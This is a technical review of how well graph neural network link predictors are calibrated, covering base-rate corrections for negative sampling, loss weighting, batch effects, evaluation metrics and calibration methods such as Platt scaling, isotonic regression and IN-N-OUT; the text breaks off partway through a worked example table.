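If the slope a isn't negative, the intercept b must be below −2.94. A negative intercept means the model overestimates links, and this one is large. With a slope of 1 it would be about −3.35, which divides the odds of a link by 28. But one point on the curve does not determine the slope. With a slope of 3 and an intercept of −4.2, pairs predicted at 60% would still be links less than 5% of the time, but pairs predicted at 90% would be links 92% of the time. The most confident predicted links on PubMed may therefore be well calibrated even though the weaker ones are badly miscalibrated.

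"Overconfident" can also mean that link probabilities are too high, but that meaning doesn't explain the abstract either. The abstract would then be describing an S-shaped curve, which the analysis does not describe. The abstract and introduction most likely swap the labels.

The slip does not affect the IN-N-OUT method, which can handle either direction because it fits separate corrections for predicted links and predicted non-links. But the survey *Uncertainty Quantification on Graph Learning* (2024) repeats the abstract's version as an established tendency of GNNs. A reader who relied on the survey would raise the confidence of predicted links. For VGAE on PubMed, that reader would expect more than 60 real links among 100 pairs scored at 60%, when fewer than five exist.

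### A check from accuracy

The paper also reports each network's AUC and accuracy before calibration, and these provide a check that doesn't depend on the diagrams. In a calibrated model, no other threshold classifies better than 0.5. On a test set with equally many links and non-links, an AUC of A guarantees that some threshold classifies at least this share of pairs correctly:

1 − √((1 − A)/2)

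If the accuracy at 0.5 is lower than that, the network's scores are shifted relative to the true odds. A scale error cannot cause the shortfall, because it leaves every logit on the same side of zero. The table applies this test to four networks, with values in per cent, assuming balanced test sets.

| Network and graph | AUC | Accuracy that some threshold must reach | Accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
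| VGAE, PubMed | 95.4 | 84.8 | 75.5 |
| PEG, CiteSeer | 90.6 | 78.3 | 70.7 |
| GCN, Bitcoin-Alpha | 87.0 | 74.5 | 57.6 |
| GIN, Bitcoin-OTC | 93.0 | 81.3 | 50.3 |

The GIN on Bitcoin-OTC ranks pairs well, but with a threshold of 0.5 it classifies them no better than chance. It must be putting nearly all pairs on the same side of the threshold.

Accuracy alone does not show which side that is. For VGAE, the GCN and the GIN, the decoder gives a strong hint. If one adds up the inner products z_i · z_j over all pairs of nodes, counting each node with itself, the total equals the squared length of the sum of all the vectors:

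Σ_i Σ_j z_i · z_j = |Σ_i z_i|² ≥ 0

The average logit over all pairs therefore cannot be negative. Almost all pairs are non-links (on PubMed, only about one pair in 4,400 is a link), so the average logit over non-links cannot be much below zero. A logit of zero means a link probability of 50%, so a network of this kind can give some non-links probabilities well below 50% only if it gives others probabilities above 50%.

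If the logits of the non-links are spread evenly around zero and those of the links are nearly all positive, the network classifies almost every link and about half of the non-links correctly, so its accuracy on a balanced test set is about 75%. VGAE's accuracy was 74.6% on Cora and CiteSeer and 75.5% on PubMed. In this situation, the pairs scored between 50% and 60% are mostly non-links, as they are in the PubMed diagram.

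This explanation cannot cover every network. The linear layer in GraphSAGE and PEG removes the constraint, yet Nascimento and colleagues found the same pattern in most of the curves they discuss, which come from VGAE, GraphSAGE and PEG. The mix of links and non-links in training and testing is another possible cause.

### U-shaped curves

Nascimento and colleagues interpret the U-shaped diagrams as showing mostly overconfidence in both kinds of prediction. Suppose, for example, that 30% of the pairs scored at 0.1 are links, as are 15% of those scored at 0.45 and 70% of those scored at 0.9.

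| Predicted link probability | Share of links | Predicted label | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | non-link | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.45 | 0.15 | non-link | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | link | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Confident predictions of both kinds are overconfident, while the hesitant predicted non-links in the middle are underconfident. The word "mostly" is therefore needed.

Ordinary overconfidence, with a calibration slope below 1, flattens the curve but leaves it rising from left to right. In a true U-shaped curve, the share of links first falls as the predicted probability rises, so pairs at 0.1 are more often links than pairs at 0.45. No slope and intercept can produce this shape. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling cannot repair it, because with a positive slope both keep the pairs in the same order. The network has ranked some pairs wrongly, and correcting this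 would need information beyond the logit.

Because link predictors can be miscalibrated in different directions on predicted links and predicted non-links, a single label such as "overconfident" can depend on how many of each the network predicts. For example, a network might be overconfident by 20 points on its predicted links and underconfident by 5 points on its predicted non-links. If it predicts equally many of each, its average confidence is 7.5 points above its accuracy, and it would be called overconfident. If nine in ten of its predictions are non-links, its average confidence is 2.5 points below its accuracy, and it would be called underconfident, although its errors on each kind of prediction are the same.

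### Other measurements

Other teams have found large calibration errors in GNN link predictors but give little information about their direction. *On Estimating Link Prediction Uncertainty Using Stochastic Centering*, by Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan, reports results for a three-layer GraphSAGE trained with ten random seeds per graph. Before any correction, the model's ECE was 35.0% on Cora, 30.0% on CiteSeer and 19.8% on PubMed. Nascimento and colleagues found 17.2%, 14.5% and 18.8% for their two-layer GraphSAGE. The two studies roughly agree on PubMed but differ by about a factor of two on Cora and CiteSeer, where the networks also had different depths and decoders. Trivedi and colleagues include no reliability diagrams or other evidence of whether their model was overconfident or underconfident.

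*Calibrating a GraphSAGE link prediction model*, a tutorial for the graph-learning library StellarGraph, provides some indirect evidence. It trains a two-layer GraphSAGE on PubMed and tests it on 6,650 links and 6,650 non-links. The ECE falls from 37.6% to 1.7% after isotonic regression, which maps the scores to probabilities using the best-fitting curve that never decreases. The 37.6% figure is unreliable because the code first rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the scores ran from 0.4 to 0.9, a probability of 0.6 would count as 0.4.

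The accuracy figures do not have this problem. Isotonic regression raised accuracy from 73% to 83%. It never reverses the order of two pairs, so nearly all of the gain must come from changing the score at which a pair counts as a link. The uncorrected network therefore had a shift, as in the table above. StellarGraph does not state its direction. The model combines node vectors by inner product, so it more likely overestimated links, unless a later layer subtracts a constant.

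Recommendation is a special case of link prediction in which the links are between users and items. *Conf-GNNRec* (2025) reports that existing GNN-based recommenders are overconfident and describes research on their confidence as being at an early stage. This fits the main pattern, because a recommender acts on its predicted links, but it is little evidence about predicted non-links.

Researchers had earlier studied the calibration of link probabilities in knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples such as (Paris, capital of, France). They found that popular embedding models, which represent entities and relations as vectors and mostly do no message passing, gave unreliable probabilities, and that Platt scaling and isotonic regression improved them. Knowledge graphs pose an extra difficulty because they rarely list false facts. A sampled "non-link" may be a true fact that nobody has entered,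 which makes a correct prediction look wrong. Rao, Krishnan and Rivero (2024) use calibration to evaluate such models in *Using Model Calibration to Evaluate Link Prediction in Knowledge Graphs*.

### Why so few studies measure it

Most work on link prediction reports ranking scores, commonly AUC and Hits@k, which do not measure calibration. Hits@k is the share of true links that score higher than the k-th highest-scoring non-link. In Nascimento and colleagues' results on Cora, GraphSAGE and PEG had almost identical AUCs, 87.9% and 88.0%, but their ECEs were 17.2% and 27.9%. Published ranking scores therefore give almost no information about whether link probabilities are too high or too low.

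Studies that do measure calibration often omit the ratio of links to non-links in the test set, which is needed to interpret the results. According to *Demystifying Distributed Training of Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction* (2025), the usual practice is to draw as many non-links as links, uniformly at random, for both training and testing. StellarGraph does this and reports the counts. Trivedi and colleagues mention only publicly available splits, and Nascimento and colleagues say that they draw non-links uniformly but don't say how many.

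The ratio of non-links to links probably doesn't explain the PubMed case, because the test set was probably close to balanced. With half of the non-links scored above 0.5, VGAE's accuracy on a test set with 29 non-links for every link would be about 52%, not the 75.5% in the paper. A ratio that high could in principle have explained the case by itself. If a network were perfectly calibrated on balanced data, the pairs it scored at 60% would be links less than 5% of the time on such a test set.

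The other test sets may not all have had the same ratio of links to non-links. On ogbl-collab, VGAE and PEG had accuracies of 46.8% and 48.1% despite AUCs of 72.3% and 85.6%. On a balanced set, a network classifies at least half of the pairs correctly if it scores a larger share of links than of non-links above 0.5, so this test set probably contained more non-links than links. Some accuracy figures may also be wrong. The accuracy listed for VGAE on Twitch is 16.3% with a standard deviation of 0.20, and the same two numbers are listed for its ECE, which looks like a copying error.

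## How the ratio of links to non-links sets the predicted probabilities

Link predictors for large graphs train on only a sample of the unconnected node pairs, and the number of non-links in that sample affects every probability the network outputs. Cora's 2,708 nodes form 3,665,278 possible pairs. Mattos, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Attribute-Enhanced Similarity Ranking for Sparse Link Prediction*, count 5,278 links among them, which leaves 3,660,000 non-links, or 693 per link. Networks usually train on one non-link per link. If a network fits such a sample perfectly, its probabilities are right for a graph in which half of all pairs are links, so they are far too high for the full graph.

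### The base-rate correction

The size of this error follows from Bayes' rule. Let x stand for everything the network takes as input about a pair. Then

odds of a link given x = (frequency of x among links / frequency of x among non-links) × (number of links / number of non-links)

Sampling fewer non-links changes the last factor. It leaves the first one alone, provided that the sampled non-links resemble the rest. To get from the training sample to the pairs on which someone uses the model, one therefore divides by the old ratio and multiplies by the new one:

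true odds = model odds × (deployment odds of a link / training odds of a link)

A score of 0.9 from a network trained on one non-link per link corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. If the network scores pairs with ten non-links per link, the true odds are 9/10 = 0.9, a probability of 0.47. Cora has about 693 non-links per link over all pairs of nodes, so the true odds there are 9/693 = 0.013, and the probability is also about 0.013. The table applies the same formula to other scores from this network.

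| Model probability | True probability, ten non-links per link | True probability, all pairs of Cora |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.0002 |
| 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.0014 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.013 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.12 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.59 |

The deployment odds have to describe the pairs the model will score, which exclude known links when the goal is to find missing ones. If 10% of Cora's links were missing, there would be 528 of them among 3,660,528 candidate pairs, and a score of 0.9 would mean a probability of about 0.13%. Trivedi and colleagues list 10,556 edges for Cora, which is 5,278 links counted in both directions. Dividing 10,556 by the number of undirected pairs would give double the correct base rate.

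The formula comes from general work on classification. Elkan (2001) proved a version of it in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, assuming that the distribution of examples within each class stays the same and only the base rate changes. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker derived it for any number of classes in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. They add that one must choose the training examples by class alone, not by their features. Some ways of choosing non-links violate this condition.

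Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi wrote the formula for undersampling, which keeps every example of the rare class and a random share β of the common one, in *When is Undersampling Effective in Unbalanced Classification Tasks?* In terms of odds, their result is

true odds = β × model odds

For Cora with one non-link per link, β is 5,278/3,660,000, or 0.0014.

The correction doesn't change how pairs are ranked. Undersampling can even improve the ranking, because it stretches the differences between small probabilities. With β = 0.1, true probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02 become 0.09 and 0.17, so an estimation error is less likely to reverse their order. But a smaller training set also makes the errors larger. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues simulated a task with 5% positives and 1,000 training examples. Balancing the classes raised the rank correlation between estimated and true probabilities from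 0.30 to 0.75 on the 89% of test points where their theory predicted a gain. Elkan argued that rebalancing has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods, and recommended training on the data as they are. That is rarely possible for link prediction because there are too many pairs. The collaboration graph ogbl-collab, for example, has 235,868 nodes and so about 28 billion pairs.

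### When the deployment base rate is unknown

The number of missing or future links is often unknown. Saerens and colleagues estimate the new base rate from the model's scores on unlabelled data:

1. Start with the base rate of the training data.
2. Correct every score with the current estimate of the base rate.
3. Average the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate, and repeat from step 2 until it stops changing.

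They tested this on artificial data with a small neural network trained on 500 examples of each class. When the true base rate was 10%, the procedure estimated it at 14.7%. Correcting the scores with this estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% when using the true rate.

Overestimating the base rate by almost five points does little harm when the true rate is 10%. On Cora the base rate is 0.14%, so an error a hundred times smaller would still be a third of the true rate. For future links, it is probably safer to estimate the base rate by counting how many new links appeared between two earlier snapshots of the graph.

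### A constant shift in the logit

Taking logarithms of both sides of the formula gives

true logit = model logit + ln(deployment odds / training odds)

The base rate therefore changes the calibration intercept and leaves the slope at 1. In *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) derive the same relation for undersampling, with an intercept of ln β. For a network trained on one non-link per link, the intercept is −2.3 when the test set has ten non-links per link and −6.5 when it contains all node pairs in Cora.

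A negative intercept like this one makes predicted links overconfident and predicted non-links underconfident. With ten non-links per link, 47% of pairs with a score of 0.9 are links. A pair with a score of 0.2 is a predicted non-link with confidence 0.8, and 98% of these predictions are right. Most of the curves Nascimento and colleagues describe show errors in this direction, though the base rate probably does not explain their PubMed result.

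A test set with a higher proportion of links than the training set reverses both errors. Suppose the training set has ten non-links per link and the test set has one. Pairs with a score of 0.6 are then links 94% of the time, so the model is underconfident in predicting them as links. Pairs with a score of 0.3 are links 81% of the time, so the model predicts a non-link with confidence 0.7 but is right only 19% of the time. Nascimento and colleagues describe the errors in this direction in their abstract, which contradicts their analysis.

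The same network can show both patterns. If it was trained with three non-links per link, a score of 0.6 corresponds to an actual link probability of 0.82 on a balanced test set and 0.31 on one with ten non-links per link. A claim that a link predictor is overconfident about links is therefore incomplete without the ratios in the training and test data.

After the correction, the network may predict no links at all, which would leave no link predictions that could be overconfident. On Cora, a pair needs a score above 0.9986 from the balanced network before a link is more likely than not. Mattos and colleagues prove a related result for random graphs in which nodes form groups and link more often within a group than across groups. If fewer than half of the pairs within a group are linked, the most accurate classifier over all pairs predicts no links. They treat link prediction as a ranking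 problem because this classifier is useless despite its very high accuracy.

The correction also assumes that the network is calibrated for its own training mix. As Phelps and colleagues point out, it does not fix other errors in the model, and a large shift magnifies errors in the slope. On Cora, for example, the correction turns a logit of 6.54 (a score of 0.9986) into a probability of 50%. If the slope on the training mix is 0.9 instead of 1, the true probability is 34%, and if the slope is 0.5, it is 3.7%. This is hard to detect with a balanced test set, because pairs correctly scored 0.9986 include only one non-link for every 693 links, and a test set made from 10% of Cora's links has only about 530 links.

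### Weights in the loss

Some researchers keep the sample as it is and give links more weight in the loss. In *Spatiotemporal Link Formation Prediction in Social Learning Networks Using Graph Neural Networks*, Mohammadiasl, Hosseinalipour and colleagues (2026) predict which students in four online courses will interact, using a two-layer GraphSAGE with an inner product. Because most pairs of students never interact, they multiply the loss on links by 20.

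Consider a group of similar pairs in which a share q are links. If the network gives them all the probability p, the average loss is

−20 × q × ln p − (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

When each link has 20 times the weight of a non-link, the expected loss is lowest at p/(1 − p) = 20 × q/(1 − q), where p is the predicted probability and q is the true one. The model's odds are therefore 20 times the true odds. An output of 50% corresponds to a true probability of 4.8%, and an output of 90% to 31%. The calibration intercept is −ln 20, about −3.0, the same as if the training set had contained 20 copies of every link. Elkan also treats weighting and resampling as two ways of making the same change.

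The effects of sampling and weighting multiply. With a weight w on links, the training odds in the formula become w × links / non-links. A weight of 20 with 20 non-links per link gives the same probabilities as a balanced sample with no weights. If the sample is already balanced, which itself raises the odds, a weight of 20 raises them by another factor of 20.

The loss that Mohammadiasl and colleagues give pairs each link with one non-link, which suggests that they trained on equal numbers of the two. Their smallest graph, from a course on Shakespeare, has 677 students and 4,702 links, or about 48 non-links per link. If they did sample one non-link per link, an output of 50% would mean a probability of about 2% for a random pair of students in that course.

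They chose the weight with a grid search that minimised false negatives. This criterion favours high probabilities, because a network that predicts a link for every pair has no false negatives. Their main measure is the AUC, which a constant shift in the scores does not affect, so the weight does not undermine their comparisons between models. The weight does matter to an instructor who takes a score above 0.5, the paper's threshold for predicting a link, to mean that two students will probably interact.

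### Scores that depend on the batch

In networks with batch normalisation, a pair's score can depend on the other pairs processed with it as well as on the pair itself. Training usually processes pairs in mini-batches. A batch normalisation layer takes each number computed for a pair, subtracts the batch average, and divides by the batch standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by a learned number γ and adds another learned number.

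Maguire and Dasmahapatra (2026) studied the consequences in *Mini-Batch Class Composition Bias in Link Prediction*. They trained six link predictors, including a GCN, GraphSAGE and BUDDY, on the usual batches of about half links and half non-links. Then they passed a batch containing only links through each trained model. Most of the models scored about half of these links as absent, even though they ranked links well on the test data. (The text describes the pairs as training edges and the caption of the figure describes them as test edges.)

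Their explanation starts from a batch of K pairs with K₊ links and K₋ non-links. It assumes that the layer before the normalisation has learned to output 1 for every link and 0 for every non-link.

1. The batch average is K₊/K, and the standard deviation is √(K₊K₋)/K.
2. After normalisation, every link has the value √(K₋/K₊) and every non-link has −√(K₊/K₋).
3. If γ is positive and the added number is suitable, links stay above zero and non-links below it.

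In a half-and-half batch the two values are +1 and −1, so zero always lies midway between the classes, and the network can rely on this. In an all-link batch, zero falls among the links, because their values differ slightly in a real network and subtracting their average leaves about half of them below zero. This would explain why the models scored half of the links as absent.

Maguire and Dasmahapatra remove the fixed midpoint by drawing the number of links in each batch uniformly at random from 1 to K − 1. In a batch of 1,000 pairs with 100 links, the normalised values are +3 for links and −0.33 for non-links. With 900 links, they are +0.33 and −3. Because both values vary between batches, the network can no longer rely on either.

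The algebra does not fully explain why this should help. It assumes from the start that the network can already tell links from non-links, and the signs of the two values stay correct whatever the share of links. The support for the method comes from the experiments:

- Hits@100 fell on average. For the GCN on ogbl-collab, it fell from 42.0% to 16.4%, and for BUDDY on Computers from 56.1% to 42.5%. On Cora, it changed by less than one point for all six models, and on Coauthor CS it rose for all six.
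- The networks' internal representations of pairs became more closely related to the nodes' classes, which played no part in the training. When the researchers clustered nodes by these representations, the agreement between clusters and classes (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose from 0.10 to 0.39 for the GCN on Cora.
- In versions of BUDDY and the GCN without batch normalisation, randomising the batches barely changed how well the representations separated the classes. This supports the claim that batch normalisation is responsible.

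The study does not measure calibration, but if a pair's score depends on its batch, no single calibration curve describes the model. In deployment, a batch of candidate pairs consists almost entirely of non-links, and by the same reasoning the model could classify about half of them as links. Batch normalisation layers normally avoid this by using averages stored during training once training ends. Maguire and Dasmahapatra do not state whether they used stored averages for the all-link batch. With stored averages, a pair's score does not depend on its batch, and only the ordinary base-rate shift remains. Randomising the batches does not remove that shift, because links still make up half of the training pairs on average.

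### Random and hard non-links

The base-rate formula holds only if the sampled non-links are representative of all non-links. Uniform random sampling meets this condition but produces mostly easy examples. Mattos and colleagues illustrate this with a graph of ten groups of 1,000 nodes, in which 90% of pairs within a group and 10% of pairs across groups are linked. The graph has 40.5 million non-links across groups and 0.5 million within them, so fewer than 2% of randomly sampled non-links are within a group, where they are hardest to tell from links.

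Many researchers therefore train on hard non-links, chosen because they resemble links, but the formula then no longer holds. Suppose a graph has 1,000 links, of which 900 are within groups, and 100,000 non-links, of which 10,000 are within groups. A network whose only input is whether two nodes are in the same group trains on all the links and 1,000 non-links. The correction multiplies the network's predicted odds by 1/100.

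| | Pair within a group | Pair across groups |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of a link | 8.3% | 0.11% |
| Model trained on random non-links | 90% | 10% |
| The same model, corrected | 8.3% | 0.11% |
| Model trained only on non-links within groups | 47% | 100% |
| The same model, corrected | 0.9% | 100% |

Correcting for the ratio of links to non-links in training recovers the true probabilities when the non-links are sampled at random. When training instead uses hard non-links, all drawn from within groups, the corrected probabilities for pairs within a group are about one ninth of the true values. The training pairs that span two groups are then all links, so the network predicts a probability close to 1 for every such pair.

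If the sampling method is known, a finer correction can repair part of this error. In the formula of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, β becomes the share of non-links kept among pairs like the one in question. The hard sampler kept 1,000 of the 10,000 non-links within groups, so β is 0.1 for those pairs. Multiplying the odds of 0.9 by 0.1 gives odds of 0.09, which is the correct probability of 8.3%. The sampler kept no non-links across groups, so no correction can recover what the network didn't learn about those pairs. Mixing some random non-links into the hard ones avoids this problem.

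Mattos and colleagues avoid the problem differently in their own method, Gelato. It samples non-links within clusters of the graph and trains with a loss that compares each link's score with those of a set of non-links. Adding the same number to all scores leaves this loss unchanged, so the intercept is arbitrary and the scores are not probabilities. Anyone who needs probabilities has to fit them afterwards.

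### Distance and degree

Kalyani I, Mathi and Sett (2025) explain in *Evaluating link prediction* that new links form mostly between nodes two steps apart, while the two nodes of a random non-link are usually further apart. A network can therefore do well against random non-links by distinguishing near pairs from distant ones.

This causes trouble when a system scores only nearby candidates, such as friends of friends. In the example above, suppose it scores only pairs within a group, where there are 900 links and 10,000 non-links. Putting this ratio into the base-rate formula turns the score of 0.9 into 45%, but the true probability is 8.3%. The score already reflects that the pair is within a group, so the correction counts that evidence twice. The right factor is still 1/100, the share of all non-links that the training sample kept. When a system filters its candidates by features that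 the network also uses, it is safer to base the correction on the share of non-links kept in training.

A node's degree, its number of links, also separates links from random non-links. A node with ten links appears ten times in the list of links, whereas uniform sampling picks every node equally often for the non-links. *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task* (Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect by comparing 26 methods on 90 graphs with balanced test sets. One method, which scores a pair only by the product of the two degrees, k_i × k_j, had an average AUC of 0.83 and ranked 13th.

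They also derived this result for graphs whose degrees follow a log-normal distribution, in which ln k is normal with variance σ². Picking nodes through their links raises the mean of ln k by σ² and leaves the variance unchanged. The logarithm of k_i × k_j therefore averages 2σ² higher for links than for non-links, with a variance of 2σ² in both groups. The AUC of the degree score is then Φ(σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 0.69 for σ = 0.5 and 0.84 for σ = 1.

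Aiyappa and colleagues propose drawing the non-links with the same bias. They list every node as many times as it has links and pick two entries at random until they find an unconnected pair. Under this sampling, the average AUC of the degree score fell to 0.54, the lowest of the 26 methods, while the GCN rose from 14th place to 2nd. Several GNNs trained this way were also better at finding communities in synthetic graphs.

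For calibration, however, uniform sampling is the simpler choice. Well-connected nodes are more likely to have another link, so degree is legitimate evidence when estimating a probability over all pairs. Degree-corrected sampling picks non-links in proportion to k_i × k_j, so β varies between pairs. For example, it is 50 times as large for nodes with 20 and 10 links as for two nodes with 2 links each. A single constant correction would then leave the probabilities too low for well-connected pairs and too high for poorly connected ones. Multiplying the model's odds by a factor proportional to k_i × k_j corrects this.

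### Why ECE misleads under imbalance

When almost all pairs are non-links, a model can easily get a low ECE. A model that gives every pair in Cora a probability of 0.00144, the base rate, has an ECE of zero over all pairs, but it cannot rank any pair above another. A model that gives every pair a probability of zero cannot rank them either, and its ECE is only 0.14%.

ECE can also be tiny when every predicted link is badly miscalibrated. Suppose a model predicts 1,000 links in Cora with a probability of 0.9 each, but only 13 are real, and its probabilities for all other pairs are accurate. The predicted probability is 0.887 too high for these 1,000 pairs, but they make up only 0.027% of all pairs, so the ECE is 0.024%.

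Measuring ECE on a balanced test set doesn't avoid the problem, because the test set has a different mix of links and non-links from the full set of pairs. In the example with groups, the network trained on random non-links has an ECE of zero on a test set with its training mix, but 17.6% over all pairs.

### What to report instead

The first requirement is to state the ratio of links to non-links in training and in testing, along with any loss weights and the method for choosing non-links. The ratio affects some ranking scores as well as the ECE. Trivedi and colleagues, for instance, report an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) of 0.89 on Cora without stating the ratio. The AUPR of a random ranking equals the base rate, so it would be 0.5 on a balanced test set and 0.0014 over all pairs of nodes.

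The calibration slope and intercept, measured on the mix of pairs the model will be used on, show whether the error comes from the base rate. If the intercept matches the logarithm in the formula and the slope is 1, the arithmetic correction is enough. Evaluations should report calibration error separately for predicted links and predicted non-links, so that the result for non-links doesn't hide the error for links. If no pair has a corrected probability above 0.5, one can compare the sum of the probabilities of the k highest-scoring pairs with the number of actual links among them. For example, if the probabilities of the top 100 pairs add up to 40 but only 10 are links, the model overestimates the number of links among those pairs by a factor of four.

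A link predictor's cross-entropy on the test pairs should appear next to that of the constant base-rate prediction, because a useless model can also have a low cross-entropy. On all pairs of Cora, the constant prediction has an average cross-entropy of only 0.011.

A ranking score is still needed alongside these measures, but the AUC is a poor choice. A model that accepts 80% of the links and 1% of the non-links has a precision of 99% on a balanced test set. On all node pairs in Cora, it would accept about 4,200 links and 36,600 non-links, so its precision would be 10%, although its AUC would be the same. Kalyani I and colleagues, who ran 58 methods on 24 networks, therefore suggest AUPR and Precision@k, the share of links among the k highest-scoring pairs. Mattos and colleagues recommend average precision, Precision@k and Hits@k, computed against all non-links.

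The number of non-links in the test makes a large difference. Maguire and Dasmahapatra report that BUDDY ranked 85% of links on Cora above the 100th-highest non-link (Hits@100), probably against a small sample of non-links. Mattos and colleagues tested against all non-links and found that only 5% of links ranked above the 1,000th-highest. The two experiments also differ in other ways, but the looser cutoff should have made the second figure higher.

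Scoring every non-link is impractical on large graphs, but one can score a random sample and count each sampled non-link 1/β times. For example, a sample of 100,000 non-links from Cora would give each one a weight of 36.6. The resulting estimates are correct on average but noisy at the top of the ranking, where adding or removing one sampled non-link can change the measured precision considerably. Reports of these estimates should therefore include the number of sampled non-links among the highest-scoring pairs.

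## Methods for calibrating link predictors

Most of the calibration curves that Nascimento and colleagues describe lie below the diagonal, so a calibration method for link predictors usually has to lower link probabilities across the whole range. Temperature scaling cannot do this, because a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 at any temperature. For example, if the calibration slope is 1 and the intercept is −1.10, only 25% of the pairs with a score of 0.5 are links.

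For VGAE on Twitch, temperature scaling only reduced the ECE from 16.3% to 16.2%. Isotonic regression, which can move scores across 0.5, cut it to 1.8%. IN-N-OUT, which Nascimento and colleagues designed for link prediction, reached 1.5%, but its difference from isotonic regression is smaller than the variation between runs.

Some models for knowledge graphs have an even larger shift. TransE, for example, scores a fact by a negative distance. The score is never positive, so the sigmoid never gives a fact a probability above 0.5, whatever the temperature. Tabacof and Costabello (2019), in *Probability Calibration for Knowledge Graph Embedding Models*, found that TransE's probabilities were too low with all four training losses they plotted.

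### Platt scaling, binning and isotonic regression

Platt scaling fits an intercept b as well as a slope a, so it can correct a shift. In the example above, it would fit a = 1 and b = −1.10, which turns a score of 0.5 into 0.25.

Histogram binning sorts labelled node pairs into bins by score and replaces every score in a bin with the fraction of pairs in that bin that are links, without assuming anything about the shape of the error. Bayesian binning into quantiles (BBQ) averages the results of many such binnings. Isotonic regression also uses observed link fractions, but requires that the calibrated probability never decrease as the score rises. If four equally large groups, in order of score, contain 5%, 20%, 12% and 70% links, it merges the middle two and gives both 16%.

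| Method | Corrects a scale error | Corrects a constant shift | Effect on the ranking of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | yes | no | none |
| Platt scaling | yes | yes | none if a is positive |
| Isotonic regression | yes | yes | creates ties |
| Histogram binning | yes | yes | creates ties and can reverse the order of bins |
| IN-N-OUT | yes | only in part | can reorder pairs |

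The flexible methods need more labelled pairs than Platt scaling, which uses all the pairs to fit two parameters. With 10% of Cora's links and an equal number of non-links set aside, each of 15 bins holds about 70 pairs. If about half the pairs in a bin are links, the estimate of that share has a standard error of about six percentage points.

Temperature scaling leaves accuracy unchanged. Nascimento and colleagues write that this is true of classic calibration methods in general, but any method that moves scores across 0.5 can change the predicted labels, as isotonic regression did in the StellarGraph tutorial.

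Calibration can ruin ranking metrics by creating ties. Before calibration, VGAE ranked 37.9% of PubMed's test links above the 20th-highest-scoring non-link (Hits@20). Histogram binning reduced this to zero. Nascimento and colleagues explain that the 20th-highest non-link scored above 0.9, which put it in the top bin. Binning gave every pair in that bin the same probability, so no link scored higher than that non-link. Isotonic regression did less damage but still lowered Hits@20 for GraphSAGE on Twitch from 20.7% to 9.5%. Yang, Timilsina and Curry (2025), in *KGE Calibrator*, report that existing calibrators often degrade the ranking of knowledge-graph models too. An easy remedy is to rank pairs by their original logits and use the calibrated probabilities only for decisions that depend on a probability.

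### Evidence from knowledge graphs

Nascimento and colleagues did not test Platt scaling, although it is the simplest method that corrects a shift. The best comparison of Platt scaling with isotonic regression comes from Tabacof and Costabello, who trained four embedding models on three knowledge graphs that include verified false facts. They measured the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for a true fact, 0 for a false one). Half of the test facts were true, and giving every fact a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25.

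Before calibration, all 12 combinations of model and graph scored worse than 0.25. After Platt scaling, all of them scored better than 0.25, and isotonic regression matched Platt scaling or beat it by at most 0.013. The results still varied by model. On WN11, a graph of word meanings, isotonic regression improved TransE from 0.443 to 0.087 but improved HolE, another embedding model, only to 0.235, because calibration cannot add information that the model's scores lack.

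Most graphs contain no verified non-links. For these graphs, Tabacof and Costabello create η false facts from each true one by replacing its subject or object with another entity. They give each true fact the weight η and each false one the weight 1/α − 1, where α is the base rate that the user specifies. With 20 false facts per true one and a base rate of 10%, the weights are 20 and 9, so true facts have 10% of the total weight. The user has to supply α because, as they point out, no method can calibrate a model without a base rate.

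With these artificial false facts, Platt scaling beat isotonic regression in five of the 12 combinations, including three of the four on FB13, a graph of facts about famous people. Artificial false facts differ from real ones, and isotonic regression, which fits a flexible curve, probably follows the difference more closely than Platt scaling, which fits a curve with two parameters. The same caution applies to uniformly sampled non-links in ordinary graphs.

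Platt scaling also extends to several relation types. *Evaluating the Calibration of Knowledge Graph Embeddings for Trustworthy Link Prediction* (2020) describes fitting a separate a and b for each relation when the task is to choose the relation between two given entities. Using a full matrix to mix the scores of all relations is risky when labels are scarce, because it would need 56,169 weights for the 237 relations in FB15k-237, a benchmark taken from the Freebase knowledge graph.

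Particle physicists use a related correction for a GNN that predicts which detector signals belong to the same particle's track. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for ACORN* (2025) fits a curve to the share of true edges at each score and recomputes the scores from that curve before building tracks.

### How IN-N-OUT sets a temperature

IN-N-OUT gives each pair its own temperature, based on how much the pair's vector changes when its edge is added to the graph. For nodes u and v, it works as follows:

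1. Run the trained GNN on the graph without the edge (u, v). Merge the two node vectors into a pair vector h, and compute the logit s from it.
2. Add the edge to the graph, run the same GNN again, and compute the new pair vector h⁺.
3. Measure the change, either as the Euclidean distance between h and h⁺ or as the vector h − h⁺. The user chooses between the two by tuning.
4. If s is positive, pass the change to a small neural network for predicted links. Otherwise, pass it to a separate network for predicted non-links. Each outputs a positive temperature T.
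5. Output the probability σ(s/T).

If the graph around two nodes already suggests that they are linked, adding the edge should change their vectors little. A large change suggests that the link conflicts with the rest of the graph, so it should lower the confidence in a predicted link and raise the confidence in a predicted non-link.

The example below has two pairs with a logit of 1.2 and two with −1.2. Suppose the fitted networks reduce to ln(1 + e^(−0.5 + 3d)) for predicted links and ln(1 + e^(1 − 2d)) for predicted non-links, where d is the distance.

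| Pair | Logit | h without the edge | h⁺ with the edge | d | T | Link probability before | Link probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | (0.8, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.6) | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
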